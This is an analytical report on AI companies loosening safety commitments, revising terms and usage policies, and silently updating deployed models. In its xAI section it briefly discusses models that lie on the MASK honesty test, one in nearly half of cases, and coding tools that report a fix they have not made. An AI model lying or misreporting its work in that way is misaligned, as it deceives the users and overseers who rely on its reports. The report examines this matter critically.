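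Across all twelve revisions, companies loosened 230 of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially (75%) by weakening, removing or relocating them. The figure is 70% if commitments that became both stricter and looser are excluded. Companies also added 173 commitments. With those included, loosened commitments make up slightly less than half of all material changes. The additions don't necessarily offset the losses, though, because a new promise to "consider" something counts as much as the removal of a firm rule.

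On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to leave out a weakening entirely as a strengthening, but they were more often vague about the weakenings they did mention. Google DeepMind, for example, had a threshold for AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It removed the number, replaced the dates with "historical rates", and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions.

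Some of this may be innocent, because the people who write a changelog may describe the themes they had in mind and miss smaller changes. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a similar problem "structural secrecy" in her study of the Challenger space shuttle disaster, where specialisation kept any one part of the organisation from seeing the whole. That would explain why changelogs are incomplete, but not why they describe weakened commitments more vaguely than strengthened ones. Zhu thinks the pattern better fits organisations that present themselves to outsiders more favourably than their conduct supports, but doesn't infer intent. The writers may instead have been more excited about the new measures.

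The results also depend on some difficult judgements. Zhu was the only human coder. A Claude model helped with the first pass, and Claude models did all the independent checks, although Anthropic, which makes Claude, was one of the companies studied. Re-runs differed from the original codes often enough that Zhu re-examined 249 rows. After that work and a further review, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The lenient rate therefore depends heavily on how generously a coder treats vague wording.

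Two other Claude models then coded a sample of fifty commitments. They agreed with Zhu 94% of the time on whether an account gave at least some hint of a change, where that question arose. They agreed less on whether the change was announced, partly announced or silent, scoring about 0.6 on a standard measure of agreement, below the 0.667 usually required for even tentative conclusions. These checks did not change the direction of the main findings, but eight revisions are too few to establish which kind of account works best.

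The rate also shouldn't be used to rank companies by openness. xAI has no rate because it published no accounts, which is worse for readers than a poor account. The pooled figures also exclude Anthropic's marked-up revisions, because a marked-up copy shows every change. No comparable figure exists for other industries, so 64% might be normal for documents of this kind.

Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version label. Most of the differences were trivial, such as corrected spelling. But by March 28, 2025, Meta had replaced version 1.1 of its framework, which covered models that matched or exceeded the most advanced existing ones, with another version 1.1 that covered only models that exceeded them. Two people could therefore quote "version 1.1" accurately and disagree about whether it applied to a model that only matched the most advanced ones.

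Outsiders sometimes notice changes that a changelog omits. When OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, complained that the framework no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (those given further training for a particular purpose). "OpenAI is quietly reducing its safety commitments," he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025). Zhu classified a closely related change, in a footnote on models derived from less capable ones, as a silent weakening.

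OpenAI was more open about another change in that revision. It stopped testing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people, and said it would manage the risk through its terms of service and by monitoring use. One outside researcher told Goldman and Kahn that this was reasonable because persuasion is hard to test before release. But it also meant that OpenAI no longer had to find out how persuasive a model was before selling it, and instead had to catch customers who misused it.

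### How Anthropic dropped its promise to pause

Anthropic's policy began in 2023 as a set of conditional promises. If a model reached a certain level of capability, the company had to have a matching set of safeguards, known as an AI Safety Level, in place. If those safeguards were not ready, the first version committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models."

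Anthropic had already softened that promise before version 3.0 removed it. In version 2.0, from October 2024, it promised to "act promptly to reduce interim risk" if it couldn't immediately put the required safeguards in place, and let its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer approve temporary measures. Zhu codes this as a silent weakening. Anthropic's changelog said the new version maintained the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Zhu's coding is somewhat harsh, because the policy still contained a narrower promise to pause training if a new model needed stronger security that wasn't ready.

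Anthropic also widened the exceptions to its policy. GovAI notes that at first, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions because of a rival only in an "extreme emergency". From version 2.0, it could do so if a rival passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards. It would then have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to act. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection.

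Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy lists what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including those against biological weapons, on its own list. It moved stronger security, enough to stop most government attempts to steal a model, to the industry list. It also introduced a Frontier Safety Roadmap of public goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments", and Risk Reports, which it now publishes every three to six months. Outside review of a report is compulsory only if the model is "highly capable" and the public version of the report leaves out information that a reader would need to judge the risk.

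Anthropic still promises to delay development in two situations, both involving highly capable models. In AI research, a model counts as highly capable if it could compress two years of recent progress into one. First, if Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained or believes it has lost its lead. Second, if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that case, it will at least match their precautions, delaying if necessary.

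Neither promise applies in a close race with a careless competitor, which is the situation Anthropic says it wants to prepare for. Anthropic itself decides whether it is ahead and whether its rivals are careful. In version 3.1, it clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this is appropriate. It already had that freedom, and stating it doesn't replace a promise to pause.

Version 3.0 also made a smaller change, at a convenient time for Anthropic. Two weeks before it took effect, Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold for automating AI research, a judgement it admitted was getting harder to make. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and left only a higher one, so Anthropic no longer had to make that judgement about its next model. It also removed the duty to make a formal safety case for any model that crossed the old threshold, though GovAI points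 out that the Risk Reports may contain much of the same analysis.

### Why Anthropic says it changed course

Anthropic gave three connected reasons in its announcement. First, its tests were less conclusive than it expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had moved slowly. Third, some of the protections the old policy seemed to require at higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. The research organisation RAND had judged that security against the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible".

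Anthropic justified loosening its commitments by arguing that if it stopped development while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

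Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason for it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced Anthropic to stop, at enormous cost and, in his view, for little public benefit. He described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities". He didn't think Anthropic had made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

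This is a good argument against the old policy, because a promise to stop when tests show danger does little good if it makes testers reluctant to find danger. But the new policy only reduces the problem. Anthropic's own staff write the Risk Reports, and the company would still find it awkward if they concluded that a new model it wanted to sell was dangerous.

Karnofsky also argued that strict targets can be poor motivators. The old policy pushed Anthropic to build strong defences against jailbreaks, because that goal was ambitious but achievable. But the higher security levels seemed so far out of reach that staff had to choose between long shots and ordinary gradual improvements. He compared this to a runner, who does better aiming for a personal best than for a world record. He admitted that nobody yet knew whether the Roadmap would motivate people as well as the threat of a pause.

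There is little reason to think that pressure from the Pentagon caused the change, although the headline of Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge* placed it in the wake of that pressure. Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, the same day that Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to accept "any lawful use" of Claude. But Karnofsky had been pushing for the change for about a year, and the limits the Pentagon wanted to remove were in its contract with Anthropic, not in this policy.

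### Was it a broken promise?

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, credited Anthropic with announcing the change to its policy before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its word. He also wrote that people had relied on the old commitments and that Anthropic had benefited from their trust. He concluded that outsiders should from now on treat the policy as a statement of intent.

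In the discussion under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", meaning that it couldn't give in to a later temptation to abandon its commitments. He also quoted Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, who had once scolded a critic for doubting that the policy made clear when Anthropic would pause. Hubinger replied that he had said only that the conditions were clear, not that Anthropic would never change them.

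Karnofsky acknowledged that Anthropic was responsible for giving people the impression that the policy was a binding promise, but pointed out that the policy had always allowed revisions and had long contained a clause about competitors. In the comments, he asked for more specific examples of who had promised what, and who had made important decisions because of those promises.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Habryka also thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held accountable for making the promise. Karnofsky is right that the old policy's full wording gave readers no guarantee. But the change was more than a routine update. Under the old policy, Anthropic would pause unless a rival's behaviour gave it an excuse not to, whereas now it has to pause only if it is clearly ahead or its rivals are careful.

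Anyone deciding how much to trust the next version can consider that Anthropic gave up its most demanding promise before that promise had required it to pause. That doesn't make its less demanding promises worthless, because it built the safeguards that the policy required at the level its models had reached, and kept them in version 3.0. It has also published a marked-up copy of every revision since, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8.

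Other reactions were mixed. Engadget reported that Chris Painter, METR's director, liked the emphasis on public risk reports but feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which a company gradually talks itself into accepting danger. GovAI's analysts opposed the change at first but became more favourable, because they preferred an honest policy to a strict one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They had been particularly concerned about the dropped commitment to pause, which they thought made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also worried that other companies would weaken their own commitments without adding similar reports.

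### A C+ at the top of the class

Some reviewers thought the whole industry was already moving toward looser safety commitments. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against catastrophic risks from AI, graded nine companies on safety. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* reported that Anthropic came first with a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind, each with a C. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI failed, along with the Chinese company DeepSeek and the French company Mistral.

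The reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause at specified danger levels. They called this "moving the goalposts". The changes varied considerably in size. OpenAI's framework, for example, still called for a halt at the Critical threshold, and OpenAI paused some of its work a month after the grades came out.

Seven outside reviewers gave the grades, using 37 indicators based mostly on public information. Five of the companies also answered a survey, but xAI, DeepSeek, Mistral and the Chinese company Alibaba did not. The panel included prominent researchers who were already very worried about advanced AI, so a different panel might have given higher grades. Mistral objected that the method penalised companies whose models anyone can download and adapt, since those users can add their own safety controls. That may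 explain part of Mistral's grade, but it doesn't affect the finding about the four companies' promises, which anyone can check by comparing versions of them.

### Keeping the rule and changing its meaning

A company can also decide that an inconvenient promise doesn't apply, which leaves no altered text for a study like Zhu's to find. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that tracks AI companies' safety policies, has documented three such disputes. The company had a defence in each case, though some were better than others.

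In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it had classified as High in cybersecurity. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, written for the Midas Project, that classification meant OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required safeguards against misalignment, the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. OpenAI wrote in its safety report that it was "activating associated safeguards", but acknowledged later in the report that these might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

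OpenAI said the wording was "ambiguous" and that it had meant to require these safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. This has some logic, because a model that soon needs human help has fewer chances to do damage on its own. Mowshowitz and Adler both read the framework and concluded that it wasn't ambiguous.

Even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI's reading is hard to accept. Gallagher reports that OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. Under its reading, the safeguards would depend on finding an ability that OpenAI couldn't reliably test for, so its uncertainty favoured release. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and OpenAI drafted this rule, interpreted it and benefited from the interpretation.

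Google's dispute was over whether it had to retest a model. Its framework called for new evaluations when an update brought "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a mode of its Gemini 3 model for difficult problems. The updated version scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for the ordinary Gemini 3 Pro.

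A Google spokesperson told the Midas Project that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations covered it. When asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and found the model safe to launch. A week later, it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with separate documentation. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on this newer model. If so, users had it for seven days before Google announced it.

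Google's first answer is weak, whichever model Deep Think used. The rule depended on what the updated product could do, and a mode that solves many more problems may also be better at dangerous ones. The two scores do exaggerate the improvement, because Deep Think is designed to use more computation on a problem than the ordinary model, so a comparison with the previous version of Deep Think would have been fairer. But Google's second answer, if true, may be enough. A promise to evaluate a model isn't necessarily a promise to publish the results, so Google could have kept its promise without giving outsiders a way to check.

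xAI has the weakest case. Its framework set a limit based on MASK, a test of whether a model lies when it has a reason to. In the version from December 2025, which Zhu quotes, the condition for deploying a system was a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2". Gallagher reports that the limit first appeared in August 2025, and that one week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model with a score of 71.9%.

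xAI responded that the model was for coding, so the limit didn't apply. The rule as Zhu quotes it covers "system deployment" and makes no exception for coding models. An exception wouldn't make much sense either. Programmers ask these tools to edit files and run tests, often without watching each step, and they need to know whether the tool has really fixed a fault or only reported that it has. A company could argue that MASK is a poor way to measure this kind of honesty, but then it should choose a better test before release, not waive the one it has.

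xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%, just inside the limit. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate, but the comparison makes sense only if it measures dishonesty.) A model that lies in nearly half of the test's cases is hardly reassuring, so the rule was lenient even when xAI followed it. In June 2026, xAI removed the number. Its framework now refers to "systemic risk acceptance criteria" that it applies to each risk, with a margin of security, and Zhu found no changelog or announcement of the change.

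## What can a provider change in its terms of service, and with what notice?

Outsiders can complain when a company reinterprets its safety framework, but they have no contract to enforce. Customers have the terms of service, which protect them less than they might expect because the company writes the terms and usually reserves the right to change them.

Under Anthropic's consumer terms, a person agrees to the contract just by accessing the service. In its consumer terms of December 2024, OpenAI promised at least 30 days' notice of changes that would materially harm the user, but other changes could take effect as soon as the company posted them. In its general terms of May 2024, Google promised "reasonable advance notice" of material changes, except for new features and urgent situations. Under both OpenAI's and Google's terms, a user who disagreed with a change had to stop using the service,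 which is much harder for someone with two years of saved work in it than for someone who opened an account last week.

The remedies were modest too. If OpenAI discontinued a service, it promised advance notice and a refund for anything prepaid and unused. It capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. A subscriber whose business depended on a suspended account could lose far more than the cap.

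### What a business can get that a consumer can't

Businesses often start from standard terms too. Under an older version of Anthropic's commercial terms, a company that hadn't already agreed electronically accepted the contract when it first used the service. Price changes took effect 30 days after Anthropic posted them, or sooner if it gave notice sooner.

Business customers can follow changes more easily than individuals. Anthropic's email notices cover its commercial terms but not its consumer terms, so individuals depend on whatever notice Anthropic gives them in the product or elsewhere.

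A large enough customer can also change the contract itself, which a subscriber to a monthly plan can't do. The reseller Carahsoft's terms for federal agencies fix Anthropic's policies at the start of an order and adjust some legal duties. For example, Carahsoft's version of Anthropic's data processing addendum requires a US government body to comply only with federal law in meeting its obligations.

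Customers can also get compensation without bargaining power. In April 2026, Anthropic stopped letting subscribers use their plans' allowances through outside tools such as OpenClaw, which runs AI models as automated agents. To keep using these tools, subscribers had to buy extra usage or pay for the API. According to Particle.news' *Anthropic Stops Covering OpenClaw and Other Third-Party Tools Under Claude Subscriptions*, Anthropic gave each subscriber a credit worth one month's plan and offered a full refund on request. The company explained that flat-rate plans weren't built for the traffic that automated agents generate.

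That explanation is reasonable, and the refund was more generous than many consumer contracts would require. But the refund didn't help users who relied on the tool daily and wanted to keep it at the old price. Anthropic's usage policy now expressly bans services that route requests through consumer subscriptions without authorisation. The company had begun blocking them months before it added that ban.

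### Training on consumer chats

In August 2025, Anthropic required every consumer to decide whether it could train its models on their chats. It had not previously used consumer chats for training, according to *Anthropic users face a new choice* (Loizos, 2025).

Anthropic used a pop-up to ask users for permission to train AI models on their chats and coding sessions, with permission already switched on, according to *Anthropic to train AI models on user chat transcripts unless opt-out* (2025). Users could switch it off in the pop-up or later in their privacy settings. Anthropic said that it would filter or obscure sensitive data and that it didn't sell user data to third parties.

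The change also extended how long Anthropic kept conversations used in training, from a default of 30 days to five years. A person who clicked through the pop-up to get back to work therefore agreed to both training and longer retention. The longer retention may matter more to someone who had typed in a medical history or a client's secrets.

Anthropic first gave users until September 28, a month after the announcement, to choose whether it could train on their chats. Later accounts give the deadline as October 8, the day the new consumer terms took effect. The permission applied to new chats and to old ones that a user resumed, so a conversation from 2024 was excluded but could be included if the user continued it.

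Anthropic announced the change, newspapers covered it, and the pop-up gave each user the choice. The default is more open to objection than the notice. Many people leave a preselected setting alone, so a high rate of permission would have been weak evidence of how many users wanted to contribute their chats. A pop-up with neither option selected would have given better evidence of consent, but probably much less training data.

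The change excluded commercial plans and API use, including use through third-party platforms, so business customers didn't face the choice. A lawyer with a personal subscription had to find a setting to keep a confidential paragraph out of training, but a lawyer using a firm's commercial plan did not.

### The usage policy that took effect in November 2026

Anthropic published its new usage policy on October 8, 2026, and gave customers five weeks' notice before it took effect. The announcement described most of the updates as clarifications of existing rules. Comparing the old and new policies supports this description for some sections, but other changes altered what customers could do.

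| Subject | September 2025 version | November 2026 version | Direction for users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement | Anthropic may act if it learns of a violation | It may act if it suspects one; a warning is now among the options | Stricter |
| Voter targeting | No personalised targeting based on individual profiles or data | No general ban | Looser |
| Automated media content | Human review and disclosure of AI use | No longer on the high-risk list | Looser |
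| High-risk decisions | Seven broad categories | Eleven defined areas, with exemptions | Mixed |
| Hardware that can injure people | No dedicated section | Human control and independent safety limits | Stricter |
| Treatment of Claude | No specific ban | No "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" | Stricter |

Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the old and new elections sections and noticed that the new one had dropped a prohibition. This section is the easiest to misread, because Anthropic's announcement called the change "refocusing" and Shanklin (2026), in *Anthropic bans 'sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior'*, described it as tightening the policy before the US midterms.

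This was the second version in a row in which Anthropic relaxed its rules on campaigning. In June 2024, it forbade using Claude to promote any candidate, party or position. In 2025, it allowed political writing but kept a ban on voter and campaign targeting, because it wanted to prohibit activity that was "misleading or invasive". Under the current rules, a campaign can ask Claude to write one honest leaflet for renters and another for farmers, and even to tailor messages to individual voters. It still can't deceive voters or track their online activity without consent. There is a good case for allowing this, since campaigns have always said different things to different audiences. But Anthropic considered such targeting harmful enough to ban a year earlier, and readers can't tell from the word "refocusing" whether the rule was loosened or tightened.

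Anthropic also loosened its rules for publishers. Since at least 2024, it had classed automatically published content as high-risk, so a qualified person had to review it and the publisher had to disclose the use of AI. Automatic publication alone no longer triggers either requirement. The rules against disinformation and fake news outlets remain.

Anthropic's description of the update as clarification is more accurate for other parts of the policy. The new section on deceptive campaigns gathers rules that were scattered across the old policy. The June 2024 version already prohibited fake reviews, although Rijo counts the ban among the biggest changes for marketers. The wording on manipulating the sources that search engines and chatbots draw on is now more specific, so a marketing firm would have trouble arguing that its network of supposedly independent review sites was allowed.

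The enforcement change lets Anthropic act on suspicion, a much lower standard than knowledge, though this may only describe what it already did. The letter to the banned user in Georgia, if genuine, relied on signals of violations, and detection systems that work from signals rarely produce certainty. The new wording also lets Anthropic respond with a warning, which is better for a user who made an honest mistake. But it makes an appeal harder to win on the text alone, because the user now has to show that there was no good reason to suspect a violation, when before they could have argued that Anthropic hadn't established one.

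The opening paragraphs of the announcement list several changes, including those on high-risk uses, hardware and abuse of Claude. They don't mention the new enforcement standard or the end of the media rule, so a customer who read only those paragraphs would have missed both. But Anthropic kept the previous version online and linked to it from the new one, so readers can compare the two.

### When "clarifying" changes the work

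A clarification can burden customers even if the company believes it is only explaining an old rule. The high-risk employment area now explicitly includes setting shifts, hours and pay. Under the current policy, a warehouse that uses Claude to draw up its rota and publishes the result automatically would have to add a review by a qualified person before the rota takes effect, and tell workers that AI was involved. These requirements wouldn't apply if Claude only followed a fixed formula without judging any individual.

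In 2025, Anthropic "clarified" that its high-risk requirements covered consumer-facing outputs and not business-to-business interactions. The 2026 version applies them to anyone who uses Claude for a listed kind of recommendation. A company that sells recruitment software to employers could have read the 2025 clarification as an exemption and the 2026 version as the end of it. Cornelißen (2026) writes in *Claudes neue Usage Policy* that once a requirement is explicit, a client or the company's own lawyers can hold a product team to it.

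A permission can become uncertain over several rewrites. Anthropic's 2024 policy expressly let police analyse data to find missing people. In 2025, Anthropic said that its rewritten law enforcement section didn't change what was allowed. The current version has no missing-persons exception, and it bans tracking people without their consent, including by analysing data collected earlier. Since a missing child can't consent, police can no longer tell from the policy whether they may search for one this way, though Anthropic may well still permit it.

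Five weeks is plenty of time to add a sentence disclosing the use of AI, but it is a short time to redesign a machine. If Claude controls equipment that could injure someone, a qualified person must now be able to watch it and stop it at any time. The equipment must also stop or hold a safe state if it loses its connection, and limits on things such as speed and force can't depend on the model's output. A small robotics firm without a separate safety controller would struggle to design, test and install one by November 12. The policy exempts equipment if a qualified person approves each set of commands first, so the firm could keep operating that way, but it would lose much of the benefit of automation.

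### How much do companies disclose about their rules?

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an annual assessment led by university researchers, is the closest thing to an industry-wide measure. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Separate indicators cover who may use a model, which uses are prohibited, how the company enforces its policy, how often it does so, and how the rules vary by region. A company can therefore get credit for publishing its rules even if it doesn't show how it applies them.

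The average score was about 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. OpenAI's score fell by 14 points, and Anthropic's and Google's each fell by five or six. The researchers had substantially revised the indicators, which may explain some of the drop. Most companies submitted their own reports, but the researchers compiled the information on Anthropic themselves. Companies that engaged more with the process tended to score higher.

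Even so, Anthropic disclosed enough to earn credit on all but two of the indicators that OpenAI did, and one of those two, its policy on retaining and deleting data, bears directly on the training change. Wan and colleagues also found that companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI scored slightly higher than the rest, mostly because they disclosed more about matters such as usage policies. The code may encourage openness, or more open companies may have been more willing to sign it.

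### What consumer law adds

US law gives companies considerable freedom to change their terms if they give customers adequate notice. In *Douglas v. U.S. District Court* (2007), a federal appeals court held that a telephone customer wasn't bound by new terms the company posted on its website without telling him. Customers don't have to keep checking a contract for changes. After they receive proper notice, continuing to use the service may count as accepting the new terms.

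The Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, can act against a change even if the contract permits it. In February 2024, its staff warned companies that it could be unfair or deceptive to start using people's data for AI training and disclose this only through a quiet, retroactive amendment. The commission had brought a similar case in 2004 against Gateway Learning, for applying a looser privacy policy to information collected under a stricter one.

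The FTC's 2024 warning was a staff blog post, so it was not binding by itself. It rests on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. That law remains in force, but a commission with other priorities could choose not to bring such cases. Consumers can't sue under Section 5 themselves, although state attorneys general can enforce their own states' consumer laws. Anthropic's training change doesn't fit the warning well, because the company told users in advance and excluded old chats unless users reopened them.

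European consumers have stronger rights. Under the EU's Digital Content Directive of 2019, a company can change a continuing digital service beyond what is needed to keep it working as promised only if the contract gives a valid reason for the change. The company must explain the change clearly and can't charge extra for it. If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the company must give reasonable advance notice, and the consumer can leave without charge within 30 days. This right to leave doesn't apply if the company lets the consumer keep the unchanged version at no extra cost. These rules can also cover free services that people get in exchange for personal data.

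A subscriber in France who lost access to OpenClaw through a Claude plan might therefore have had a right to cancel, even if Anthropic hadn't offered refunds. The subscriber would first have to show that the contract included this access. Anthropic could argue that it sold a subscription to its own apps and only tolerated the outside tools. The directive protects only consumers, so a small French company with the same complaint would have to rely on its contract and on national law.

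## Can outsiders tell when a deployed model has changed?

Outsiders can now detect some changes to a deployed model cheaply, but they usually can't tell what changed or whether it matters. They have only the model's answers to compare, and these can vary from one request to the next even if nothing has changed. European consumers can sometimes cancel when a digital service changes for the worse, but they have to notice the change before they can use that right.

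### What can change behind a name

A provider can change a model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, by training it further. The provider can also store the weights less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and can alter its answers. Together AI, which hosts other companies' models, publishes the precision it uses, but Abraham and Bucknall found that six other hosting services, including those of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, do not.

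Much about a deployed model can change while its weights stay the same. One example is the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) attributes three incidents with xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025 to system prompts altered by rogue employees or bad updates. Providers also adjust classifiers. According to Facchini, when Anthropic brought Fable 5 back on July 1, 2026, it added a new safety filter but did not change the weights.

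A provider can send requests made under one model name to different models. Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5 launched in ChatGPT as a system of models behind a router that switches to deeper reasoning for some questions. A provider can also limit how much computing a model uses to reason before it answers. A lower limit saves money and time but can make answers to hard questions worse.

Some changes are accidental. In 2025, faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's responses for weeks before anyone detected them, and at their peak they affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Customers had little chance of finding the cause themselves because they see much less of the system than Anthropic does.

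### Aliases and snapshots

Developers choose a model by putting its name in each request. The name may be an alias, which the provider can point to a newer version, or a snapshot, which the provider promises to keep fixed. DeepSeek's alias deepseek-chat dates from May 2024, and the company's public notes record ten releases of the model behind it over nineteen months. A developer could have tested a product on the first release and ended up running it on the tenth without changing a line of code. Developers could learn of these changes from the notes, but not from the alias, which stayed the same.

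Aliases aren't always easy to recognise. The name gemini-3.7-flash looks like a specific version, but on October 8, 2026, Google announced in its changelog that requests for it now went to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Only two of the nine model providers that Abraham and Bucknall studied publish a central list of the snapshots their aliases point to.

Snapshots are more stable, though their output can still change. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex* documentation describes them as a way to keep "performance and behavior" consistent. But Facchini found that OpenAI also warns developers that its infrastructure changes a few times a year, which can alter the same model's output. Anthropic's promise to keep its snapshots fixed excludes infrastructure, routing, safety filters and default settings.

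In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) measured how often the configuration behind a model name varies. Over two months, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names a total of 69,600 times and recorded each response's "fingerprint", a code OpenAI provides to identify the configuration that produced the response. The snapshot gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 returned 163 different codes, and the most common one accounted for only 8.4% of its responses.

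This shows that OpenAI served the snapshot in many configurations, but the researchers compared only the codes and did not test whether its answers changed. Most of the 163 configurations could have behaved almost identically. OpenAI has since deprecated the field and left it out of its newer API, so developers using that API no longer get even this limited evidence.

Hashes can identify model versions more reliably. The hosting service Replicate labels each version with a hash, a code computed from the version's contents. An evaluator who keeps the hash can later confirm that the service is running exactly the same files.

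### Which version did the safety tests cover?

A safety report helps customers only if they are using the version that the company tested. Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard measures how well outsiders can check this using public information. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models, with 29 questions about topics such as changelogs, notice of model retirements and safety evaluations.

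On average, the companies earned 44.4% of the available points. OpenAI had the highest total, with 23 out of 37, and Meta had the lowest, with 8. Two questions about chatbots didn't apply to Cohere, so it was scored out of 35. It earned 22 points, a slightly higher percentage than OpenAI's.

None of the nine gives outsiders a way to match an API response to the safety evaluation of the version that produced it. OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5, for example, gives results for models called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. Developers could request a snapshot called gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the report doesn't specify which snapshot the results describe. Anthropic came closest by stating that it had tested the final released snapshot of Claude Opus 4.7, but some of its dangerous-capability figures were the highest scores from several internal versions, including versions without safeguards.

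The companies test their models, and seven of the nine publish numerical safety results. Chatbot users have even less information than developers, because none of the seven companies with both a chatbot and an API discloses which snapshot the chatbot is running.

One person scored all the companies, and a co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score them independently. Meta also limited access to its API during parts of the study, which made some of its practices harder to verify. The totals are therefore approximate. The finding that no company offers a full match is more reliable, because the researchers searched for counterexamples and a single one would have refuted it.

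Outsiders who want to run their own tests may also face legal obstacles. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine companies restrict benchmarking in their terms. Cohere does so explicitly. The other five ban using their services to build competing products, and a company could try to apply that ban to benchmarking. In July 2025, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a clause, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university researcher is a less likely target than a direct rival, but can't rule out enforcement.

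### The same audit a year later

An audit of an AI system describes how it behaved on the day of the test. Facchini, of the Technical University of Munich, measured how well the results of one audit held up over time. A model acting as a venture capital investor read a start-up pitch and a short profile of the founder, then decided whether to invest and how much. Within each comparison, the pitch stayed the same while the founder's name and university varied. Half of the invented founders had attended Harvard, Oxford or Tsinghua, and the rest the University of Utah, the University of Sussex or the Harbin Institute of Technology.

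Facchini tested four models in September 2025, then tested them or newer models in September and October 2026, adding five more pitches in the last round. In each run, Facchini gave a model 216 founder profiles, 25 times each. The experiment took 248,400 requests over 13 months.

By September 2026, Google had shut down Gemini 2.0 Flash, Mistral had retired Mistral Large 2411, and Together AI had withdrawn DeepSeek-V3.1 from the service Facchini used. Of the four original models, only OpenAI's gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 was still available under its old name. This is the same snapshot that returned 163 fingerprints to Ristea and Mavroudis.

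It still favoured founders from elite universities, but by less. On average, it offered them about €17,000 more in 2025 and about €13,000 more a year later. Measured in standard deviations, which account for how widely the offers varied, the premium fell from 0.47 to 0.37. It had barely changed five weeks later, in October 2026, when it was 0.38.

The evidence that the model's behaviour changed is good but not conclusive. Facchini tested nine effects together, including those of gender, origin and university. If nothing had changed, a difference as large as the one between the two years would arise about once in 200 tries. But no single effect, including the elite premium, passed the strictest test, which corrects for testing nine effects and treats the 36 founder names, not the thousands of requests, as the sample. The prompts were identical in both years, so a change in wording can't explain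 the result. But the 2025 records don't include the model name that OpenAI returned, so readers have to infer which model was used that year from the code Facchini ran.

The newer models also favoured elite founders, though not always in the same way. Facchini's figures imply that DeepSeek's 2025 model funded about 62% of founders from elite universities and 55% of the others, while its successor funded about 91% and 57%. Among founders who got money, the gap between the two groups' average investments fell from about €30,000 to €9,000. An auditor who looked only at the size of investments would have concluded that the new model treated founders more equally, even though founders from less famous universities had fallen much further behind in their chance of getting any money.

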